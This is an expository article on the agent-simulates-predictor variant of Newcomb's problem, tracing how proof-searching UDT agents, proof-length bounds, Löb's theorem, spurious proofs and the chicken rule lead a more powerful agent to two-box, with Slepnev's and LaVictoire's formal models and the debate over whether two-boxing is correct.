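# Proof-length limits and the agent-simulates-predictor problem

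## Newcomb's problem for an agent that searches for proofs

Agent simulates predictor (ASP) is a variant of Newcomb's problem, a problem in decision theory in which a predictor forecasts an agent's choice between boxes of money and fills the boxes according to the forecast. In ASP, the agent has enough computing power to work out the predictor's forecast before it chooses. This extra power makes one well-studied kind of agent do worse, getting $1,000 when it could have had $1,000,000.

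A proof-searching agent decides by looking for mathematical proofs about what each of its actions would yield. Proofs can be arbitrarily long, so the search needs a stopping point, and the simplest is a limit on proof length. From 2010 onward, a small group of people studied such agents to make precise updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai had proposed in 2009. Most of them posted on the forum LessWrong, and some worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. UDT evaluates an action by what would follow if the agent's decision algorithm gave that output wherever in the world the algorithm runs.

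### The problem as a program

The physicist William Newcomb devised the original problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a clear box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A highly reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted one-boxing.

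The contents are already fixed when the agent chooses, so two-boxing always adds $1,000 to whatever one-boxing would give. Yet only the agents who one-box leave with a million dollars. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes, recommends taking both boxes. Evidential decision theory treats the action as evidence about the contents and recommends taking one. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) argues that both theories misdescribe the causal structure of the situation.

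In *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), the programmer Vladimir Slepnev turned the story into a few lines of code. The world is a program U() that takes no input and returns the payoff. The agent is a program A() inside it, which returns 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing. Both are deterministic, and A() has access to the source code of both. In the notation of Slepnev's later post *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Newcomb's problem looks like this:

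```
def U():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0
    return box2 if A() == 1 else box1 + box2
```

The program calls A() once to determine what goes in the opaque box and once to compute the payoff. The first call is the predictor, which here runs the agent's program to the end and so never errs.

In a world this simple, the agent hardly needs proofs. A commenter on Slepnev's first post pointed out that it could replace A() with 1 and then with 2, run U() each time, and choose the number that gives the better result. The reply in the thread was that U() might not call A() directly. The predictor might instead run a program with different code that always returns the same value as A(). An agent that replaces only explicit calls to A() would then hold the prediction fixed and take both boxes. An agent that searches for proofs can prove that the two programs return the same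 value. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, count this as an advantage of the approach, because nobody has to tell the agent where in the world its copies are.

### How the agent chooses

A proof-based agent works within a formal system, a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference under which a computer can check any proof. The usual choice is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which can express statements about what programs return. The agent goes through the possible proofs in order of length, up to a fixed maximum, and keeps every proof of a statement of the form "if A()=a then U()=u". These are payoff proofs, often called moral arguments in the forum posts. When the search ends, the agent returns the a from the payoff proof with the largest u.

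In Newcomb's problem, the payoff of each action can be proved without reasoning about how A() works, so both proofs are short however complicated the agent is. If A()=1, the second line of U() sets box2 to 1,000,000 and the last line returns box2, so U()=1,000,000. If A()=2, box2 is 0 and the last line returns 1,000 + 0, so U()=1,000. The agent compares the two payoffs and returns 1. The predictor's call to the same program also returns 1, so the opaque box is full and the payoff is $1,000,000.

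In logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. Since A()=2 never happens, "if A()=2 then U()=1,000" is true whatever the boxes contain, and so is "if A()=2 then U()=7". Slepnev's explanation of why the agent still chooses well uses only the payoff statement on which the agent acts. Let u be the largest payoff found and a the action paired with it. The agent returns a, so the premise A()=a is true and U() returns u. The search has found a proof for 1,000,000, so u is at least that. U() can return only 1,000,000 or 1,000, so u is 1,000,000 and the action is 1.

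The agent cannot use this argument to predict its own choice. The argument assumes that the formal system is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system like PA cannot prove its own consistency. PA therefore cannot rule out that the search will find a proof that two-boxing pays a billion.

### Length, consistency, soundness and Löb's theorem

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, measures the length of a proof in characters rather than lines, because a single line can be arbitrarily long. A proof-length bound, or cap, is the greatest length that an agent or predictor will examine. For example, an agent with a bound of 10,000 never examines a proof of 10,001 characters.

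A formal system is consistent if it proves no contradiction. A system that proved both "A()=1" and "A()=2" would be inconsistent, and since anything follows from a contradiction, it would also prove that every action pays a billion. A system is sound if everything it proves is true, so if a sound system proves "U()=1,000", then running U() returns 1,000. Soundness is a stronger condition than consistency. For example, adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA gives a system that is still consistent (by Gödel's theorem again) but not sound. PA cannot prove its own consistency, but ZFC, the stronger standard axioms of set theory, proves that PA is both consistent and sound.

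Soundness limits what a proof search can find, whatever the bound. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies it to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players may cooperate or defect and does better by defecting whatever the other does. One program cooperates only if it finds a proof, within a set bound, that its opponent cooperates with it. Against an opponent that always defects, that statement is false, so a sound system contains no proof of it and the program defects whatever its bound.

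By Löb's theorem, if a system like PA proves "if P is provable, then P is true", it also proves P. A consistent PA therefore cannot prove this statement about its own proofs for every P. For example, if PA proved "if 0=1 is provable, then 0=1", it would also prove 0=1 and so be inconsistent.

Real programs must eventually stop searching, so they need a version of Löb's theorem with limits on proof length, and Critch proved one. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k. Suppose the system proves, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters then p(k) is true. If f grows fast enough (with an efficient encoding of proofs, anything faster than the logarithm of k will do), then the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. Critch's introductory example is a pair of copies of a program like the one above, each of which cooperates only if it finds a proof that the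 other will. When the bound is large enough, both find the proof and cooperate, though one might expect them to wait for each other until both searches run out. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the copies would do, and every one of them got it wrong at first or gave an invalid argument. The theorem's main application extends the result to pairs of different programs. They cooperate if their bounds are large enough and each cooperates whenever it finds a proof, within its limit, that the other will.

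### Proof by simulation and the cost of searching

The payoff proofs in Newcomb's problem are short because they don't depend on how A() works. One can also prove what a program returns by simulation, which means writing out its run and checking that each state follows from the last. Every program that halts has such a proof, even when no cleverer argument exists.

A proof that records every step of a program is at least as long as the program's running time, up to a constant factor. A commenter on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) argued that it is longer, because each recorded state has to include the contents of the program's memory, which may hold about t symbols after t steps. Over a run of T steps, this adds up to on the order of T² characters. The commenter expected the true length to be polynomial in the running time, which is precise enough for the arguments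 about ASP.

Finding a proof takes far more computation than writing it down. An agent that has no information about which strings are proofs has to try every string. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are 50 strings of length one and nearly 10<sup>17</sup> of length ten, and each further character multiplies the number by 50. Exhaustive search up to length L therefore takes a number of steps exponential in L.

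An agent that searches for proofs up to length L never finds a proof of its own action by simulating itself, because its run takes exponentially many steps in L and a transcript of that run is far longer than L. If a predictor halts quickly enough, though, the transcript of its run fits within L. The agent in ASP learns the predictor's verdict by simulating it in this way.

### Spurious proofs and the chicken rule

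So far the agent has finished its search before acting. It can choose badly if it instead acts on the first payoff proof it finds for each action. Slepnev's *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012) has a world that returns 5 if A()=1 and 10 otherwise. Suppose the agent first proves "if A()=1 then U()=5" and "if A()=2 then U()=0". It compares 5 with 0 and returns 1. Now A()=2 is false, so "if A()=2 then U()=0" is true, and because the program halts, that statement is also provable. The agent has made no logical error, but it gets 5 when action 2 would have returned 10.

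Such a proof is called spurious, meaning that it is a valid proof about an action's payoff, but its conclusion holds only because the agent does not take that action. Spurious proofs are also possible in Newcomb's problem. Vladimir Nesov's *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012) describes a contrived ordering of proofs that starts with proofs of "if A()=1 then U()=0" and "if A()=2 then U()=1,000". An agent that acts on these two statements takes both boxes, which makes the first statement true.

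Löb's theorem can produce spurious proofs even without a contrived ordering. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof that this pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets 5, and if it takes the $10 it gets 0".

1. Suppose P is provable. Given enough time, the agent finds a proof of P and takes the $5.
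2. Then P is true. The first half holds because the agent took the $5 and got 5, the second because the agent did not take the $10.
3. The formal system can carry out steps 1 and 2 itself by reasoning about the source code. So it proves "if P is provable, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem it proves P, and the agent takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly, since in their agent a proof can only ever trigger taking the $5. An agent that considers any payoff proofs it finds, shortest first, takes the $10 here because the intended proofs are very short. But that depends on the world being easy to analyze. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Slepnev adds a long computation to the branch of the world program that pays 10. The intended proof then has to work through the computation, while the spurious one skips it and stays about as short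 as before. Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem.

The original agent, which searches to its bound and then takes the action with the largest proven payoff, is safe from spurious proofs if the bound is high enough to include the intended ones. It will find a proof of "if A()=2 then U()=10", so a spurious proof that the same action yields 0 doesn't change its choice. If the bound is too low, the search may find the spurious proof and miss the intended one.

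Nesov and Slepnev's remedy is the chicken rule, or diagonal step, which Slepnev calls playing chicken with the universe. If the agent finds a proof that it will not take some action, it takes that action at once. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the system proved the spurious "if A()=1 then U()=42". It also proves "if A()=1 then U()=1,000,000", and U() cannot return both, so it proves that A() is not 1. The rule then makes the agent return 1, which means the system has proved something false. A sound system proves nothing false, so the spurious proof does not exist. The agent never has to apply the rule, because having it in the code keeps the system from proving that the agent will not take some action.

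Slepnev's 2011 version of this agent relies on a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that can tell whether any program ever stops, and therefore whether a statement has a proof of any length. Nesov showed how to do without the oracle. If the intended payoff proofs have length at most L, the agent only needs to apply the chicken rule to proofs up to slightly more than 2L long, because joining an intended proof to a spurious one of similar length gives a proof, about 2L long, that the agent doesn't take the action. This requires knowing L in advance. Slepnev's 2012 agent avoids that requirement by setting the chicken rule's length limit at 10<sup>L</sup>, where L is the length of the longest proof it has found.

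### Why the search had a limit

Slepnev's first agent had a maximum proof length because, without an oracle, an agent that looks for all payoff proofs always has a longer string to try, so it never finishes and never chooses. Agents with time limits and no oracle came first, and the oracle was introduced largely to get rid of an arbitrary limit, according to a comment on *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* (2012). Slepnev had complained in 2011 that the limit was a "magic constant" that nobody could derive from the world program. Soares and Fallenstein likewise let their agent search proofs of every length. They accept that this takes a halting oracle because they mean the algorithm as a definition of the best action, not as something to run.

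In ordinary Newcomb's problem, the exact limit on proof length hardly matters. The predictor runs the agent's own program until it finishes, so the agent one-boxes under any limit high enough to allow the two short payoff proofs. Raising the limit a thousandfold changes only the running time.

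## How a longer proof search leads the agent to take both boxes

A predictor that runs the agent's whole program needs at least as much computing power as the agent. In April 2010 Gary Drescher, a computer scientist who had written about Newcomb's problem, proposed a version in which the agent is the more powerful of the two. It makes two assumptions:

- The predictor does not simulate the agent in detail. It works from a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and of how much the agent can compute.
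- The agent runs UDT and can simulate the predictor completely.

The agent simulates the predictor and learns whether the million is in the opaque box. UDT would normally treat the prediction as dependent on the agent's own decision. But here the agent has already deduced the prediction and assigns it probability 1, and conditioning on its own choice can't change a probability of 1. With the contents of the opaque box fixed, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing, so the agent takes both boxes.

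The predictor can also conclude, without simulating anything, that the agent will two-box. It needs to know only that the agent runs UDT and can work out the prediction, because such an agent will two-box whichever prediction it finds. So the predictor leaves the opaque box empty, the agent correctly learns this by simulating the predictor, and the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. There is no infinite regress, because only the agent simulates the other party.

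The agent does badly even though neither it nor the predictor makes a mistake. Drescher pointed out that the agent would do better with a different decision theory, provided that the theory recommends one-boxing here and the predictor can work that out.

### The prisoner's dilemma behind the problem

Drescher credited Wei Dai and others with earlier discussions of prisoner's dilemma variants that raise a similar difficulty. In 2009 Dai described two players with similar decision theories who move one after the other, with the second seeing the first's move. Under ordinary Bayesian reasoning, seeing that move removes the second player's uncertainty about it, and with it any correlation between the two moves, so defecting is the better reply. A UDT player does not update on what it observes, so it still treats the two moves as linked and still cooperates.

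Dai then gave the second player enough computing power to simulate the first, and so to deduce the first move. UDT sets aside observations but has no similar rule for the results of its own calculations. Once the second player is certain of the first move, the correlation is gone and it defects. The first player expects this and defects too. With the payoffs Dai used in the same discussion, each gets 1 instead of the 5 they would get from mutual cooperation.

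Dai traced the trouble to a part of UDT that he called the mathematical intuition subroutine, which works out the logical consequences of each possible choice. If this subroutine is designed to be as accurate as possible, it simulates the opponent whenever it can. A less accurate subroutine might lead to a better outcome, but UDT as Dai had formulated it optimizes only the choice, not the subroutine's methods, so the player has no way to decide not to simulate.

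A later commenter asked how the first player could predict the second with less computing power. The commenter wondered whether the first player could reason that the second, because it could simulate the first, would conclude that their moves were uncorrelated and defect no matter what. The predictor in ASP reasons the same way.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had proposed timeless decision theory, a close relative of UDT, did not accept that extra computing power could leave an agent worse off. Yudkowsky argued that a rational agent can always use less of it, so an agent that regrets having it must be following an inconsistent theory. Dai replied that an agent cannot always use less, because its opponent may be unable to simulate it and so have no reason to trust that it is doing so. Dai called the weaker players who do better in such cases "stupid winners".

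Extra computing power helps in some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, where a player who can compute the opponent's move wins every round. But in the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem, the other party's move depends on what it expects the agent to do, and the agent's computing power changes that expectation.

*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes another such game, which Slepnev described in 2011 and Soares and Fallenstein discussed in 2015. A human and a UDT agent that can fully simulate the human each write down an integer between 0 and 10. If the two numbers sum to 10 or less, each player is paid the number it wrote. Otherwise neither gets anything. A human who relies on the agent's ability to simulate them can write 9. The agent deduces this, and its best reply is to write 1.

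### Slepnev's formal model

Slepnev published Drescher's problem on LessWrong in 2011, with Drescher's permission, and added a formal model. His post is listed first on LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page.

The agent in the model is the one from *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. Its proof-length bound is M characters, and its formal system can be PA. The predictor is also a proof searcher. It examines every proof of up to N characters, where N is much smaller than M, and looks for a proof of what the agent will do. If it finds one, it fills the boxes accordingly. Writing P() for the predictor, with 1 for a prediction of one-boxing, the world program becomes:

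```
def U():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if P() == 1 else 0
    return box2 if A() == 1 else box1 + box2
```

Only one line differs from the program for ordinary Newcomb's problem. The predictor is now a different, much faster program instead of a second call to A().

Slepnev gave the predictor one advantage, which he called epistemic. Its formal system is the agent's system plus an axiom stating that the agent's system is consistent. He did not specify what the predictor does if it finds no proof either way, which some readers criticized. This omission doesn't affect the result, because the predictor does find a proof, which runs as follows.

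1. **The predictor puts some definite amount X in the opaque box.** P() examines finitely many strings and then stops, so it has a definite output, and X is either 0 or 1,000,000.
2. **The agent will find a proof that the box holds X.** P() is a program that halts, so a transcript of its run proves what it returns. M is large enough for the transcript to fit.
3. **The agent will find proofs that one-boxing yields X and that two-boxing yields X + 1,000.** Both follow from line 2 and the last line of U() in a few more steps.
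4. **If the agent one-boxes anyway, it has found another proof about one-boxing.** The agent takes the action with the greatest proven payoff. Two-boxing has a proven payoff of X + 1,000, so there must also be a proof that one-boxing yields some Y at least as large as that.
5. **In that case the agent's system is inconsistent.** If A() returns 1, a transcript of the agent's own run proves that A()=1. Together with the two payoff proofs for one-boxing, this proves both U()=X and U()=Y, and X and Y are different numbers.
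6. **The agent's system is consistent, so the agent two-boxes.** The first half of this line is the predictor's extra axiom.

The predictor therefore leaves the opaque box empty. The agent finds proofs that one-boxing yields 0 and that two-boxing yields 1,000, so it takes both boxes.

The argument cannot use the value of X, because X depends on the output of P(), and P() is still running when it examines this proof. The conclusion is the same whether the box is empty or full, so the predictor can determine what the agent will do before returning its own output.

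Line 5 depends on the agent's actual choice as well as the two conflicting payoff proofs. On their own, "if A()=1 then U()=X" and "if A()=1 then U()=Y" imply only that A() is not 1, which the system can prove without contradiction when the agent in fact two-boxes. The contradiction arises because the agent acts on one of the two statements and so makes A()=1 true.

### How a short proof covers a long search

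The predictor is far too weak to run the agent. If N is a million characters and the alphabet has 50 symbols, the predictor examines about 10<sup>1,700,000</sup> strings. If the length of a transcript grows as the square of the running time, the transcript of the predictor's run has about 10<sup>3,400,000</sup> characters, which is well within a bound of M = 10<sup>4,000,000</sup>. The agent has to examine every string up to length M, which is more than 50<sup>M</sup> strings.

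The predictor's proof describes this search without carrying it out. M has four million digits, but it can be written briefly as "10 to the power 4,000,000", and the proof uses it only in line 2, to check that M exceeds the length of the predictor's transcript. Lines 2 and 5 both mention transcripts, but the predictor does not write them out. It proves that every halting program has a transcript, which takes the same few lines whether the program runs for ten steps or 10<sup>4,000,000</sup>.

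In Slepnev's model, Drescher's "general understanding" of the agent therefore consists of the agent's source code, a lower bound on M, and the axiom that the agent's system is consistent. This is enough for the predictor because the agent follows a simple rule. It picks the greatest proven payoff, so if it has a proof of what is in the box, it must take both boxes.

Only line 2 requires the agent's search to be long. If M were too small for the transcript, the agent might never learn X, and the predictor could not take the remaining steps. Once M is large enough for the transcript, increasing it further changes nothing, so an agent with a much larger bound still gets $1,000.

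### What the agent proves, and what it fails to prove

The two payoff statements the agent acts on are true. The box is empty, so one-boxing would yield nothing and two-boxing yields $1,000. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* defines the best action as the one that the agent's formal system proves optimal, if there is one. Here the system proves that two-boxing is optimal, so the agent still takes the best action by that definition, but it no longer gets the million dollars.

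In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, the agent one-boxes because it proves "if A()=1 then U()=1,000,000". That statement is also true in ASP, because A()=1 is false, but the agent does not find a proof of it. If it did, it would one-box for the proven payoff of 1,000,000, and line 5 would make its system inconsistent.

The proof could have written out the agent's own run and shown that A() returns 2, so that anything follows from A()=1, but that transcript is much longer than M. It could instead have shown that the predictor is reliable, so that a one-boxing agent would have found a full box. That requires proving that the predictor's system proves nothing false about the agent, and the agent's axioms are too weak to do so.

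A commenter on a later version of the model found this asymmetry worrying. The agent's system proves that one-boxing yields 0 but not that it yields 1,000,000, although a formal system could prove both statements or neither.

### Why the predictor needs a stronger system

Without the extra axiom, the predictor's argument stops at line 5. The predictor could show that if the agent one-boxes, the agent's system is inconsistent, but it could not rule out that inconsistency. A consistent system like PA cannot prove its own consistency, so a predictor with exactly the agent's axioms cannot prove that the agent's system is consistent.

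For any particular n, a system of this kind can prove the weaker statement that it contains no proof of a contradiction up to n characters long. The length of these proofs grows roughly as a power of n. Finishing line 5 would require n to be at least the length of a transcript of the agent's run, which is exponentially longer than M, and M is already enormously larger than N. So the predictor would never reach such a proof.

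The agent cannot have a matching axiom that the predictor's system is consistent. The predictor's system contains all of the agent's system, so with that axiom the agent's system would prove its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system does. Some readers therefore called the predictor's advantage unfair. The agent can examine longer proofs, but the predictor can prove more about the agent than the agent can prove about the predictor.

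### LaVictoire's two cases

In 2015 the mathematician Patrick LaVictoire gave each party one of these two strengths, then swapped them. He called one arrangement "agent trusts predictor" and the other "agent simulates predictor". Slepnev pointed out in the comments that the second is close to his own model. LaVictoire replied that he had quoted Drescher's statement from Slepnev's post and had somehow skipped the half with the formal model.

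In both cases, the weaker axioms are PA and the stronger ones are ZFC, which proves that PA is sound. Both cases rest on one lemma. Suppose A() is a program that returns 1 or 2, and ZFC has a proof, about log T characters long, that A() finishes within T steps. Then ZFC can also prove, again in about log T characters, that A()=1 if and only if PA proves "A()=1".

The two directions of the lemma have different proofs:

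- If PA proves "A()=1", then A()=1, because ZFC proves that PA is sound.
- If A()=1, then PA proves it, because A() finishes within T steps and PA can write out the run.

The length log T is about the number of digits in T. The ZFC proof has to include the number T, but not T steps. The PA transcript may be polynomially longer than T, but this doesn't matter because ZFC proves only that the transcript exists. So the lemma allows a short ZFC proof to reach a conclusion about everything that PA could prove by a very long calculation.

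LaVictoire's agent also searches in a different order from Slepnev's. It first looks for a proof that one of its actions yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It takes the first action for which it finds such a proof, and two-boxes if it finds none. Spurious proofs cannot mislead this agent, because whenever it acts on a proof, it takes the action the proof assumes.

#### Agent trusts predictor

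Here the agent searches ZFC proofs of up to N characters, and the predictor searches PA proofs of any length. The predictor's search ends as soon as it has proved which choice the agent makes. It fills the box if the proof is of one-boxing and leaves it empty if the proof is of two-boxing.

The agent's search takes a number of steps exponential in N. That number can be written briefly, as something like 50<sup>N</sup>, so the lemma applies and its proof fits easily within N characters when N is large. The agent's system therefore proves that the predictor is right, meaning that the box is full if and only if the agent one-boxes. The search then goes through its list.

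- **$1,001,000.** The agent would need a full box and two-boxing, and a correct predictor rules that out. If ZFC had a proof that some action yields $1,001,000, the agent would take that action and get a different amount. ZFC would then prove a contradiction, because it can also write out what happened. So if ZFC is consistent, the search finds nothing.
- **$1,000,000.** For the same reason the search finds no proof that two-boxing yields this amount. It does find a proof that one-boxing does, which follows directly from the lemma.

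The agent one-boxes. Its search is finite, so there is a proof in PA that it one-boxes, even if the shortest such proof writes out every step of the run. The predictor finds this proof and fills the box.

In this case, the agent can prove that the verdict matches whatever choice it makes, but it has no access to the verdict. The same kind of link made ordinary Newcomb's problem easy.

#### Agent simulates predictor

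Now the predictor searches ZFC proofs of up to N characters, and the agent searches all proofs in PA. This agent needs a halting oracle because its search has no limit.

The lemma now applies to the predictor, which is the program with the short, bounded search. ZFC proves that the predictor expects one-boxing if and only if PA proves that it does, and likewise for two-boxing. So the agent can prove whatever the predictor expects, and ZFC has a short proof that the agent can do this.

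- **The box is full.** PA proves that two-boxing yields $1,001,000. The agent looks for this amount first. It can't act on a proof that one-boxing yields $1,001,000, since one-boxing never pays more than $1,000,000 and PA would have proved something false. So it two-boxes.
- **The box is empty.** No action yields $1,001,000 or $1,000,000, so the agent cannot act on a proof of either. In the third round PA proves that two-boxing yields $1,000, and the agent two-boxes.

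Both possibilities lead to two-boxing, and the argument is short enough for the predictor to find, so it predicts two-boxing and leaves the box empty. As in Slepnev's model, the predictor does not need to assume its own verdict.

### Search length and axioms compared

The table sets Slepnev's model beside LaVictoire's two cases.

| Model | Longer search | Stronger axioms | Agent's choice | Agent's payoff |
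|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slepnev, 2011 | Agent (M much larger than N) | Predictor (extra consistency axiom) | Two-boxes | $1,000 |
| LaVictoire, agent trusts predictor | Predictor (all PA proofs) | Agent (ZFC) | One-boxes | $1,000,000 |
| LaVictoire, agent simulates predictor | Agent (all PA proofs) | Predictor (ZFC) | Two-boxes | $1,000 |

In every row, the party with the longer search has the weaker axioms, so the table doesn't show whether search length or axiom strength decides the outcome. An agent with both advantages would search all proofs in ZFC, while the predictor searches PA proofs of up to N characters. The predictor then fails to find a proof of the agent's action, because it would have to rule out an inconsistency in ZFC, which PA cannot do. It falls back on its default, which in LaVictoire's setup is to leave the box empty. The agent simulates the predictor, proves that the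 box is empty, and two-boxes for $1,000. If the default were to fill the box, the agent would get $1,001,000 and the predictor would be wrong.

Stronger axioms therefore don't stop an agent from taking both boxes if its proof search is long enough to find the predictor's prediction. The agent that trusts its predictor wins because it has strong axioms and also cannot simulate the predictor's search. If it could prove what was in the box, it would take the extra $1,000 even though it could also prove that the predictor is accurate.

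Slepnev also devised a variant in which the predictor has limited computing power and runs the agent for a fixed number of steps instead of proving theorems. The agent's running time then matters directly, and the predictor's axioms are no longer part of the problem.

### A version without length limits

LaVictoire's two cases pair a bounded search with an unlimited one. Another version, also from 2015, has no bounded search. Jessica Taylor had the idea, and LaVictoire wrote it up on behalf of Benja Fallenstein. One party has an ordinary halting oracle, and the other has a second-level oracle, which also covers programs that consult a halting oracle.

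The weaker system in this version is PA+Π<sub>1</sub>, which is PA with every true Π<sub>1</sub> statement added as an axiom. A Π<sub>1</sub> statement has the form "for every number n, φ(n)", where a finite calculation can check φ(n) for any particular n. "PA is consistent" is one, since it means that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction in PA. No ordinary program can list the axioms of PA+Π<sub>1</sub>, but a halting oracle can recognize them, because a Π<sub>1</sub> statement is true exactly when a search for a counterexample never stops. Determining what PA+Π<sub>1</sub> proves requires the second-level oracle. ZFC is again the stronger system, as it proves that PA+Π<sub>1</sub> is sound.

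The lemma now covers any statement φ built from Π<sub>1</sub> statements with "and", "or" and "not". ZFC proves that "φ is true" and "PA+Π<sub>1</sub> proves φ" are equivalent. If PA+Π<sub>1</sub> proves φ, then φ is true by soundness, as before. For the converse, φ can be written as alternatives joined by "or", where each alternative consists of Π<sub>1</sub> statements and negations of Π<sub>1</sub> statements joined by "and". If φ is true, at least one alternative is true. Its Π<sub>1</sub> parts are then axioms of PA+Π<sub>1</sub>. Each negated part is a claim that a counterexample exists, which PA can prove by checking the counterexample.

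This lemma covers programs that consult a halting oracle about proofs. The earlier lemma could not, because such programs have no transcript that could be written out in PA. "ZFC has no proof of this payoff" is a Π<sub>1</sub> statement, so if an agent's choice depends on the answers to such questions, the choice is a combination of Π<sub>1</sub> statements and the lemma applies to it.

The same two results follow. An agent with a halting oracle for ZFC, facing a predictor with the second-level oracle for PA+Π<sub>1</sub>, proves that the predictor is accurate, so the agent one-boxes. If the systems and oracles are swapped, the predictor proves that the agent two-boxes whether the box is full or empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

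This version has neither an M nor an N, and LaVictoire no longer needs to assume that some bound is sufficiently large. The agent's loss therefore does not depend on particular limits, or on the exponential amount of computation needed to search for proofs. The agent loses because it can settle every question on which the predictor's prediction depends, while the predictor can prove what the agent will do with the answer.

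## The view that two-boxing is correct or the problem badly posed

Some people who worked on UDT did not see ASP as evidence of a fault in the theory. Some of them thought an agent that has worked out what is in the box is right to take both boxes, while others thought the problem unfair or incomplete. If any of these views is right, nobody needs to limit the agent's proof search.

### The predictor as a rock

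In November 2010 Slepnev listed ASP among five open problems in decision theory, in the comments on *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), which he had posted as cousin_it. Nesov replied that the predictor in ASP is in effect a rock with a prediction painted on it. The agent's choice cannot change the painted prediction, and it cannot change a verdict the agent has already deduced. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 whichever prediction the rock bears, and the agent ends up poor only because the problem statement gave it a rock that predicts two-boxing. Nesov treated the number-writing game the same way. The human who writes 9 is a "$9 rock", and the best reply to 9 is 1.

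The obvious objection is that an agent that always one-boxes gets $1,000,000 from the same predictor. Nesov considered this comparison a mistake and called it explicit dependence bias. Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* illustrates the bias with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the world program takes the agent's action as a parameter. The program gets its prediction by calling agent2(), which has different code from the agent but always returns the same value. A reader who looks only at the parameter concludes that two-boxing always adds $1,000. The prediction depends on the agent's decision just as much as the parameter does, but the notation doesn't show it. Nesov's remedy is to replace the parameter with the agent's program, which leaves a world program with no inputs, and then work out from scratch what depends on what.

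According to Nesov, people who rank one-boxers above two-boxers in ASP make a related error. They treat the agent's whole algorithm as a parameter of the problem, so that the box is full for one algorithm and empty for another. But each algorithm defines a separate decision problem with its own stipulated outcome, and an agent in one problem cannot move to another. Nesov allowed that a person deciding which AI to build does choose between algorithms, but this is a different decision from the one the finished agent makes.

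Some philosophers defend two-boxing even in ordinary Newcomb's problem. Wolfgang Schwarz, criticizing a paper by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, holds that taking both boxes is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more than taking one. Almost everyone who takes one box leaves with a million, but Schwarz doesn't think this shows that they chose rationally. Supporters of UDT can't use this defense, since they count one-boxers' success in UDT's favor. To defend two-boxing in ASP, they need Nesov's narrower claim that the prediction depends on the agent's choice in Newcomb's problem but not in ASP.

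Drescher disputed that claim. He agreed that the prediction does not depend on the choice in UDT's sense of dependence. The disagreement was over whether that is the right sense to use in making decisions, and he did not think UDT's own answer could settle it. Slepnev agreed with Drescher, noting that a human like himself could win in this situation while UDT could not.

Another exchange in the thread supports Drescher. A reader asked why UDT doesn't one-box in ASP whatever it finds in the box, since in other problems it gives up money it can see in order to follow a better policy. Slepnev answered that the proof-based agent finds no proof that one-boxing leads to a prediction of one-boxing, because it doesn't "know" that it will use only a small part of its computing power. On this account, the dependence is missing partly because of what the agent cannot prove about itself.

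In 2023, 13 years after Nesov's original comment, Dai replied that the predictor is not a rock, because it reaches its prediction by reasoning about the agent. As in Drescher's original statement, it infers from the agent's decision theory and computing power that the agent will two-box. The human who writes "9" uses the same kind of reasoning. This suggests that an agent should set aside logical facts as well as observations, but Dai considered it an open problem how to do this without causing other difficulties.

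Dai's distinction is easy to test by replacing the agent with a program that always returns 1. A rock's prediction stays the same, but Slepnev's predictor finds a short proof that the program one-boxes and fills the box. Nesov could accept this and still say that the prediction depends on which program is in the world, not on what that program chooses. The disagreement is therefore about whether a decision theory is meant to recommend the best action to an agent whose program is already fixed or to describe the best program to have.

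Nesov's view has since changed. In reply to Dai, Nesov preferred a version of ASP in which the agent can simulate the predictor but doesn't have to, or can ignore the result. Each party's behavior can then affect what the other finds out. The agent therefore cannot take the prediction as given from the start, so the rock argument no longer applies directly.

### The predictor's extra axiom

Some readers of Slepnev's 2011 post thought it unfair that the predictor has a consistency axiom when the agent cannot have a matching one. A commenter on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* made the related point that, without such an axiom, the agent has no proof that the predictor is reliable. One could argue that two-boxing is then correct, because an agent that trusts an unreliable predictor and one-boxes may get nothing.

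In the 2011 thread, a reader questioned whether the work was relevant to building safe AI. Slepnev replied that he had taken a long time to understand Newcomb's problem because he kept denying its assumptions, and that people can't tell which assumptions are useful until they have explored what follows from them. He gave the example of number theory, which seemed hopelessly abstract until it found a use in cryptography. The reader answered that questioning assumptions can also be useful, since anything follows from a false one. Slepnev's advice is a good reason to study the model, but it doesn't show that the agent's loss is independent of the axiom.

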